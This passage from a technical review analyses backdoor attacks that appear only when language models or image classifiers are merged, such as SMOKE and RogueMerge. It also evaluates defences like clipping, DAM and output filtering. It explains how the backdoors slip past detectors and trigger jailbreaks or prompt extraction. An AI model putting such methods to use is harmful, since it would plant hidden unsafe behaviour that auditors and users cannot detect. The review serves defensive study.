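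The effect depends on merging both adapters. When Ding paired each with an unrelated coding adapter, harmful answers stayed at or below about 16 percent, the same figure as for the coding adapter alone. The attack is therefore hard to find by accident, but it also fails if a merge creator picks only one of the adapters.

Ding adds both adapters at full strength. A plain average would halve each of them, and these results don't show whether the attack would survive that.

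### One constituent near the edge of safety

SMOKE needs only one malicious constituent. Without a second model to cancel the mask, the attacker has to rely on whatever change the merge happens to make. If $\nu$ is the difference between the merged model's weights and the malicious model's, then for task arithmetic

$$\nu = (\lambda_{\text{adv}} - 1)\,\tau_{\text{adv}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{adv}} \lambda_j \tau_j.$$

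The attacker can't calculate $\nu$ in advance, and prepares for it by simulating unknown partners, much as in RogueMerge.

Chen and colleagues give a theorem about where such a model must lie. They define a safe region as all the weights for which the model is sufficiently likely to give a safe answer to a harmful request that contains the trigger, and they assume that the shift $\nu$ can't exceed some maximum length. According to the theorem, some weights inside the safe region move outside it after a merge, and all such weights lie no further from the region's boundary than that maximum length.

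The claim about location is correct. A straight path from inside the region to outside has to cross the boundary, so the starting point can't be further from the boundary than the length of the path. But this is also true of a model that nobody has tampered with and that happens to stop refusing harmful requests after a merge, so it doesn't distinguish an attack from an accident. "Close" is also relative to the length of the shift, which may be long if the partners have had a lot of training, so a model could meet the condition without being especially fragile.

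The existence claim requires stronger assumptions. The loss has to be smooth, and at some point on the boundary of the safe region, its slope must be nonzero and a possible merging shift must point outwards. This already assumes much of what the theorem is meant to show. The proof also has a gap, because the slope at the boundary describes what happens after a small step, but Chen and colleagues conclude from it that the whole shift ends outside the safe region.

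The toy example shows how this can fail. A model at (1, 0.25) is just outside the harmful strip. A shift of −0.1 in the second weight takes it to (1, 0.15), which is harmful, but a shift of −1 takes it through the strip to (1, −0.75), which is harmless again. Choosing a shorter shift repairs the proof, because the theorem allows any length up to the maximum, but the attacker can't choose the length in a real merge.

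Even with this repair, the theorem leaves out most of what the attack needs:

- It treats the shift as fixed, although the formula shows that $\nu$ depends on the malicious model itself unless $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$.
- It concerns only prompts with the trigger, so it doesn't show that the merged model stays safe without it.
- A model outside the safe region no longer reliably gives the safe answer. It might write nonsense instead of harmful instructions.
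- It finds weights that work for one shift, whereas the attacker needs weights that work for many unknown ones.

A second theorem addresses the last point by giving an upper limit on the average backdoor loss over unseen merges. The limit tightens as the attacker trains against more simulated shifts. The theorem assumes that the attack already works on the simulated shifts, that real shifts have low rank and limited length, and that they are no harder to overcome than the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary. One step in the proof cites another bound to replace the number of weights in the model with its logarithm, but the details are not worked through. Without that step, the limit would be useless for a model with billions of weights.

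### Other changes can activate the backdoor

There is some experimental evidence that a SMOKE model's refusals are fragile. Chen and colleagues took the malicious Llama-3.1-8B model, which refused every test request, and stored its weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory. Without any merging, the model then complied with 92 percent of requests with the trigger and 72.5 percent without it. Light fine-tuning on 1,000 instruction-following examples had almost no effect, with compliance below 1 percent.

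Fine-tuning the malicious Qwen-3.5-9B model on 200 examples of safe behaviour raised its compliance with triggered requests from 0 to 96 percent. This result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' suggestion elsewhere that safety training may push such a model deeper into the safe region. It fits better with the idea that the malicious model sits in a small region of safe weights, with unsafe weights in several directions. The two fine-tuning experiments used different models, data and learning rates, so they don't show which changes are dangerous.

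### How well SMOKE works

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues merged the malicious model with one or two others, using task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates across these merges, as percentages of 120 harmful requests. "Keywords" means that they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and "judge" means that another language model decided whether the answer was harmful.

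| Base model | Malicious model alone, with or without trigger | Merged, no trigger, keywords | Merged, no trigger, judge | Merged, with trigger, keywords | Merged, with trigger, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 8–18 | 10–18 | 91–94 | 76–81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 2–4 | 2–33 | 86–89 | 72–83 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93–96 | 82–86 |

In clean merges, which used the base model in place of the malicious one, the keyword count with the trigger never exceeded 7 percent.

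With the trigger present, the judge's figures are lower than the keyword count's because an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful. The keyword count can also miss harmful answers, because its list of refusal phrases includes everyday words such as "never" and "cannot". This may be why the two measures disagree about Gemma under TIES, where the judge marked the answers to about a third of requests as harmful even without the trigger. A merge creator who tested that model's safety would probably notice a problem, whereas the merged Qwen models appeared completely safe until the trigger was present.

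Chen and colleagues normally add every task vector at full strength ($\lambda = 1$), well above the range Zhang and colleagues consider typical. When merged with one other model, the Qwen backdoor worked on more than 91 percent of requests for every coefficient from 0.4 to 1.4. Plain averaging of more models was a harder test for the backdoor. The table compares the two approaches for Qwen, again as a percentage of requests by keyword count.

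| Models in the merge | Average, with trigger | Full strength, with trigger | Full strength, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 95 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 95 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 95 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 95 | 24.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

When four models are merged, the attack nearly always works if they are combined at full strength and mostly fails if they are averaged. These merges differ only in the coefficient, so dilution probably explains the failure. A backdoor that appears only after merging can therefore fade like an ordinary one.

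Merging seven models at full strength produces a model that complies with almost every request, with or without the trigger. Chen and colleagues attribute this to interference between the merged models. All of these merges included the malicious model, so it is unclear whether seven benign models would have failed the same way. If they would, merging could undo a model's safety training even without an attacker.

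### The effect on normal performance

Chen and colleagues present the malicious model as a safety specialist, a description that fits because it refuses all harmful requests. It does worse than the base model on other tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 60.1 percent in coding, against 69.4 percent for the base model, and 49.8 percent on multilingual questions, against 56.8 percent.

Adding it to a merge of a coding model and a multilingual model lowered the coding score from 78.3 to 71.6 percent and the multilingual score by about a point. But it raised the score on an ordinary safety test from 73.8 to 83.3 percent. A merge creator who wanted a safer model and didn't know the trigger would see the improvement they hoped for, along with somewhat weaker coding.

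### Safe constituents don't guarantee a safe merge

Attacks split across several models give the attacker more control over what cancels, but someone has to merge the right models together. If a merge creator picks three models at random from 50 suitable ones, the chance of including one particular malicious model is 6 percent, and the chance of including both halves of a malicious pair is about 1 in 400. Merge creators don't choose at random, though, and Ding points out that the attacker could present the adapters as a set or recommend using them together. A joint merge between companies would be harder to exploit this way unless the attacker controlled two of the participants.

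SMOKE removes the need for a matching partner, but its outcome depends on a shift that the attacker can't see. It works well for small merges and large coefficients, but poorly for averages of four or more models. An attacker targeting one known merge creator might prefer a pair, while one who uploads a model and waits would probably do better with SMOKE.

In both cases, the merged model can be unsafe even if every constituent passes a perfect audit, because the merged model has different weights from any model the auditor examined. Existing backdoor detectors also generally failed to flag the MergeBackdoor and SMOKE constituents.

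A platform can't easily solve this by testing combinations in advance. Ding considers a repository of 10,000 adapters, which has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion groups of three, even before anyone varies the coefficients. The merge creator has much less to test, since they know which models they combined and already have the merged model.

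## What checks before and after merging catch

Someone who doesn't fully trust a model they plan to merge can inspect it, repair it before merging, change the merging method, test the merged model, or filter its inputs and outputs. Researchers have tried all of these against the attacks described so far. Several weaken a backdoor, but most either leave it working on a large share of inputs or make the merged model noticeably worse.

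### Inspecting a constituent

The check that takes the least compute compares the task vectors with each other. Zhang and colleagues measured each constituent's average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the others in merges that contained a RogueMerge model. In the jailbreaking merge, the malicious model's distance was 0.9634, within the benign models' range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. Clustering the vectors didn't separate malicious from benign models either. Task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular to each other anyway, so one more perpendicular vector doesn't stand out. Comparing a suspect with other models for the same task should be more sensitive, at least to attacks that enlarge the weight update.

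Other tools try to reconstruct the backdoor. For image classifiers, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign images to each class, and flags a class if its patch is unusually small. In 2024, BadMerging's developers ran it on both the malicious constituent and the merged model. The average anomaly score was 1.2, well below the detection threshold of 2. A second detector, MM-BD, was also ineffective. Neural Cleanse may have failed because BadMerging uses a patch that already fools the base model. If the base model has similar weaknesses for many classes, the patch for the attacker's target class won't be unusually small.

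BAIT checks a language model for backdoors by using its output probabilities to reconstruct text an attacker might want it to produce. It gave RogueMerge's target output a score of 0.38, far below the 0.85 threshold for flagging a backdoor. GenLLMGuard searches for the trigger instead, but its top 20 candidates didn't include the real one.

Testing a constituent model's behaviour works better if the attack has no trigger. RogueMerge's jailbreaking, prompt injection and system prompt attacks respond to ordinary attack prompts, so a merge creator who tries such prompts tests for the same weakness an attacker would exploit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is a challenge for those three attacks. But testing a constituent can't find a backdoor with an unknown trigger or harmful behaviour that appears only after merging.

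### Repairing a constituent before merging

Norm clipping, a defence from federated learning, limits the length of a task vector. If the limit is $C$, the merge creator replaces $\tau_i$ with

$$\tau_i' = \tau_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\tau_i\rVert}\right).$$

Zhang and colleagues tested clipping and two kinds of retraining against RogueMerge. The table gives attack success rates in percent after merging by task arithmetic. Utility is the average score of the merged model that includes the backdoored one, as a percentage of the base model's score.

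| Repair | Backdoor | Utility | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 132 | 69.8 | 49 | 78 |
| Clipping, $C = 1.5$ | 80 | 130 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 67.7 |
| Clipping, $C = 1$ | 40.5 | 123 | 40.3 | 44 | 68.3 |
| Clipping, $C = 0.5$ | 0 | 112 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.3 | 132 | 58.3 | 49 | 77.3 |
| Distillation | 59.8 | 130 | 65.5 | 45 | 74 |

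The paper calls the loss of utility from clipping prohibitive, because reducing backdoor success to about 40 percent lowers utility by about 10 percent and eliminating the backdoor lowers it by about 20 percent, though these are differences of 9 and 20 percentage points. However, clipping at $C = 1$ leaves the merged model about as useful as a clean merge without the attacker, which scored 123. Eliminating the backdoor leaves utility 11 points below the clean merge, which is still a substantial loss.

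Clipping weakens a backdoor by scaling down any task vector longer than a limit $C$. For these vectors, halving $C$ has the same effect as halving the merging coefficient. The merge creator doesn't know which model is malicious, so they must apply clipping to every model, which also weakens the models' useful skills.

Zhang and colleagues also say that clipping leaves prompt injection and system prompt extraction largely unaffected. This is true of extraction, which succeeded less than 10 percent of the time in clean merges and still succeeded 66 percent of the time with the strictest limit. But prompt injection already succeeded 33 to 34 percent of the time in clean merges, so clipping removed most of the increase caused by the attack when it reduced the rate from 49 to 36.7 percent.

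In the fine-tuning test, the merge creator trained the malicious model on clean instruction-following data before merging it. This hardly affected the backdoor, and training for longer didn't help. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly teach the model to stop responding to the trigger. Jailbreaking fell by about 11 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the weights involved in harmful answers are close to those involved in following instructions.

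Distillation trains one model to imitate the output probabilities of another, called the teacher, which here was a smaller instruction-tuned Llama model. It lowered backdoor success by about 40 points and utility by 2 points, twice the reduction in backdoor success that clipping achieved for the same loss of utility. This was the best trade-off of the repairs in the table, but the trigger still worked more than half the time.

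Zhang and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes selected weights, and used examples of the attack prompts to choose the weights. It reduced prompt injection to 45 percent, jailbreaking to 63 percent and system prompt extraction to 37.3 percent, with almost no loss of utility. They describe these reductions as slight, although extraction fell by half. A merge creator can easily collect jailbreaking prompts, but not examples of an unknown trigger.

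Repairing the model after the merge did no better against Merge Hijacking. Merge Hijacking tested fine-pruning by fine-tuning the merged Llama-3-8B model on 300 clean examples and then removing 20 percent of the weights in each layer. The trigger still worked every time, and accuracy on the attacker's task, MRPC, fell from 74.4 to 71.6 percent. BadMerging also found fine-pruning ineffective.

### Subtracting a backdoor vector

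Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence designed for merging, called injected backdoor vector subtraction. The merge creator makes a backdoor vector of their own, $b_{\text{own}}$, with a simple trigger such as a white square, and subtracts it from the merged model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \mu\, b_{\text{own}},$$

where $\mu$ controls the strength of the defence.

This can work only if the white-square backdoor has something in common with the attacker's. As evidence that it does, Pawlak and colleagues cite their finding that adding a BadNets vector strengthens BadMerging. They call the defence assumption-free because the merge creator doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data, but it still relies on the important assumption that the two backdoors share structure.

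The defence reduced attack success on merges of one BadMerging model and nine clean models for the same task. With $\mu = 0.3$ and a white square, attack success fell from 27 to 21 percent on CIFAR100 and from 84 to 67 percent on ImageNet100, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. With $\mu = 0.5$, attack success fell to 11 percent on CIFAR100 and 51 percent on ImageNet100, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 points.

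The defence was much less effective against their own strengthened attack, which combines five backdoor vectors. With $\mu = 0.3$ and the white square, success fell only from 97 to 95 percent on CIFAR100 and stayed above 99 percent on ImageNet100. For $\mu = 0.5$, they report a larger fall on CIFAR100, to 65 percent. However, all the figures in that row, including the variation between runs, are identical to those for an attack that combines four vectors, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

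Pawlak and colleagues call their method a simple baseline rather than a final solution, and they leave its use on language models to future work. The small loss in accuracy may depend on the type of merge. They note that adding clean task vectors can offset the damage from subtraction, and these merges had nine clean vectors for the same task. A merge of models for different tasks would usually have only one model per task.

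### Masking weights that respond to a trigger

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* takes a more selective approach, called Defense-Aware Merging (DAM). It uses two masks, $M_1$ and $M_2$, to decide which parts of the task vectors to keep:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\,(M_1 \odot M_2 \odot \tau_i).$$

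Where either mask is zero, the merged model keeps the base model's weight.

DAM's first mask removes changes that make the tasks interfere with each other. The second is meant to remove the backdoor. Since the merge creator doesn't know the trigger, DAM searches for a perturbation for each task that imitates a trigger's effect on the merged model. It then adjusts the second mask to suppress the weights that are most sensitive to this perturbation. DAM alternates between improving the two masks. It needs unlabelled images from every task but no training data from the contributors.

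The table shows the main results for merges of six image classifiers with two or four TrojViT backdoors. All figures are percentages averaged over the six tasks. Concrete is a merging method that uses only the first kind of mask, and SAU is a method for repairing a merged model.

| Method | Accuracy, two backdoors | Attack success, two backdoors | Accuracy, four backdoors | Attack success, four backdoors |
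|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.5 | 53.8 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| AdaMerging, by layer | 85.5 | 37.1 | 85.6 | 40.7 |
| Concrete with AdaMerging, by layer | 85.9 | 37.7 | 86.6 | 44.8 |
| AdaMerging or Concrete, then SAU | 85.7 | 37.1 | 86.0 | 39.5 |
| DAM | 85.2 | 35.8 | 85.9 | 36.1 |

Yang and colleagues say that DAM lowers attack success by 2 to 10 points and reduces accuracy by about 1 point. That is a fair summary when DAM is compared with Concrete. Compared with AdaMerging, however, DAM lowers attack success by only 1.3 points with two backdoors and 4.6 with four. AdaMerging is not a security method, but it accounts for most of the reduction in attack success over plain averaging and also raises accuracy by about 14 points. Tuning each layer's coefficients therefore seems to help more than DAM's second mask does. This may apply only to backdoors like TrojViT, since BadMerging's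 on-task attack succeeded 99 percent of the time under AdaMerging.

The averages also combine very different results from individual tasks. With two backdoors, the aerial-scene trigger worked on 43 percent of images after DAM, about the same as on a clean aerial-scene model. The satellite-image trigger still worked on 86 percent. Since these triggers also work on clean models, even a defence that removed every planted backdoor might not bring their success rate close to zero.

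DAM worked better when Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each compromised task. With two backdoors, average attack success fell to 24.5 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for averaging with the same extra models. But someone merging models wouldn't know which tasks were compromised, so they might have to find a second model for every task.

Yang and colleagues also tested DAM against BadMerging and concluded that DAM defends against it. With two backdoored models, adding BadMerging raised average attack success only from 35.8 to 36.4 percent. But this average covers several tasks with other backdoors, so it doesn't show how often BadMerging's own patch worked.

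### Adding resistance to triggers

*From Parameters to Feature Space* proposes a newer defence for image classifiers, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). It argues that subtracting weights is a poor way to remove a backdoor, because the same weights may be important for useful tasks. LFPM instead trains an extra "anti-backdoor" model and merges it with the suspect one:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{anti}}.$$

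Here, $\tau_{\text{merged}}$ is the total change that merging made to the base model, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the anti-backdoor model to use. LFPM requires the merge creator to have a separate dataset of labelled examples. It searches for internal changes that resemble a trigger's effect, then trains the anti-backdoor model to classify the examples correctly despite those changes. It is also designed to make the repaired model robust for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

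The anti-backdoor model is designed to counteract backdoors, an effect that a benign CIFAR100 model had by accident on BadMerging's patch. *From Parameters to Feature Space* reports strong protection for both fully fine-tuned and LoRA models. The paper dates from June 2026, and its results come from LFPM's own developers.

Averaging in more models is a simpler way to weaken some backdoors, as Chen and colleagues found with SMOKE, but it also weakens each model's useful skills.

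### Testing the merged model

A merge creator should repeat the behavioural tests after merging, since a merge can become unsafe even if every constituent passes. Attacks without a trigger should be easy to find this way. If a model gives harmful answers to a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent test requests all miss the problem is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails on 5 percent of requests, 60 tests have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. TrojanMerge made merged models comply with more than 70 percent of requests under task arithmetic, so even five tests would almost certainly find a failure.

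One harmful answer doesn't prove that someone attacked the merge, because some clean models also comply with harmful requests. The merge creator can run the same tests on each constituent and on merges that leave out one constituent at a time. These merges take little compute because they need no training. If leaving out one model makes the problem disappear, that model probably contributes to it. In an attack split between two models, leaving out either one should make the problem disappear.

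Ordinary tests will not reveal a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger, no matter how many are run. SMOKE's backdoor stayed inactive without its trigger in most of the merged Qwen models.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter can stop some attacks without removing the backdoor from the weights. Merge Hijacking tests paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrites each prompt before the merged model receives it. If the rewritten prompt leaves out the trigger word, the backdoor doesn't activate.

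Paraphrasing the prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo reduced attack success from 100 percent to between 38 and 45 percent on the three merged tasks, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points. This is a good trade-off compared with most repairs, but every prompt requires an extra call to another model.

They also tested CleanGen, which checks the merged model's output as it writes. For each token $o$, it compares the probability that the merged model assigns with the probability from a reference model:

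$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{p_{\text{merged}}(o)}{p_{\text{reference}}(o)}.$$

If the ratio is too high, CleanGen uses the reference model's token instead. This completely stopped Merge Hijacking from producing its fixed word, but accuracy fell by 9 points on MRPC, 25 on QNLI and 28 on hate speech detection. The reference model had been fine-tuned to classify news topics, so CleanGen probably replaced many correct answers that the reference model wasn't trained to give. A reference model trained on the merged tasks might cause less damage.

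CleanGen was less effective when the backdoor made the model give a wrong label instead of an unrelated word, reducing attack success from about 96 percent to between 70 and 72 percent. A wrong label is harder to detect because it is a plausible answer. The suspicion threshold in these tests was 20, so even if the merged model were certain of a label, CleanGen would flag it only if the reference model gave it a probability below 5 percent.

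For images, the BadMerging paper tested Scale-up, which looks for triggered inputs by scaling the pixel values and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Scale-up was also ineffective in these tests.

### How far to trust these tests

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own attacks, who had little reason to tune a defence until it worked. Most of the defences they chose were not designed for merging. Researchers who developed defences specifically for merging had good reason to tune them, but Yang and colleagues tested theirs mainly against TrojViT, and the defence by Pawlak and colleagues did poorly against their own strongest attack.

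The three merge-specific defences are for image classifiers, so their results provide little evidence about how well they would work against Merge Hijacking, RogueMerge or SMOKE. Zhang and colleagues excluded guardrails that filter a deployed model's inputs and outputs, on the grounds that these don't address the malicious weights. A merge creator would still want to know how many harmful answers such a guardrail blocks.

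### What a merge creator can do now

The most useful precaution is to choose carefully which models to merge. A merge creator can favour models from developers with a known record, and compare an unfamiliar model's task vector with those of other models for the same task. An unusually long vector is a reason to investigate, and clipping it to a normal length has little downside. Distillation from a trusted teacher model, if one is available, may weaken a backdoor further.

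For image classifiers, it is worth collecting some unlabelled images from each task and using them to tune the merge with DAM, or at least with layer-by-layer AdaMerging. This tuning also improves accuracy. For language models, paraphrasing and output filters are easier to add, and the merge creator can measure how much they degrade responses to ordinary prompts before deployment.

After merging, the creator should test the exact model they plan to deploy, using both its intended tasks and harmful requests, and compare the results with those of the constituent models. They should repeat the tests after any further merging, fine-tuning or reduction in numerical precision, because each changes the weights. If they record every constituent model and its coefficient, they can rebuild the merge without any model that later turns out to be malicious.

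None of these checks can rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. If a single triggered failure could cause serious harm, as in a system that reads road signs, the person merging the models should use only models that they trained themselves or whose training they can verify.
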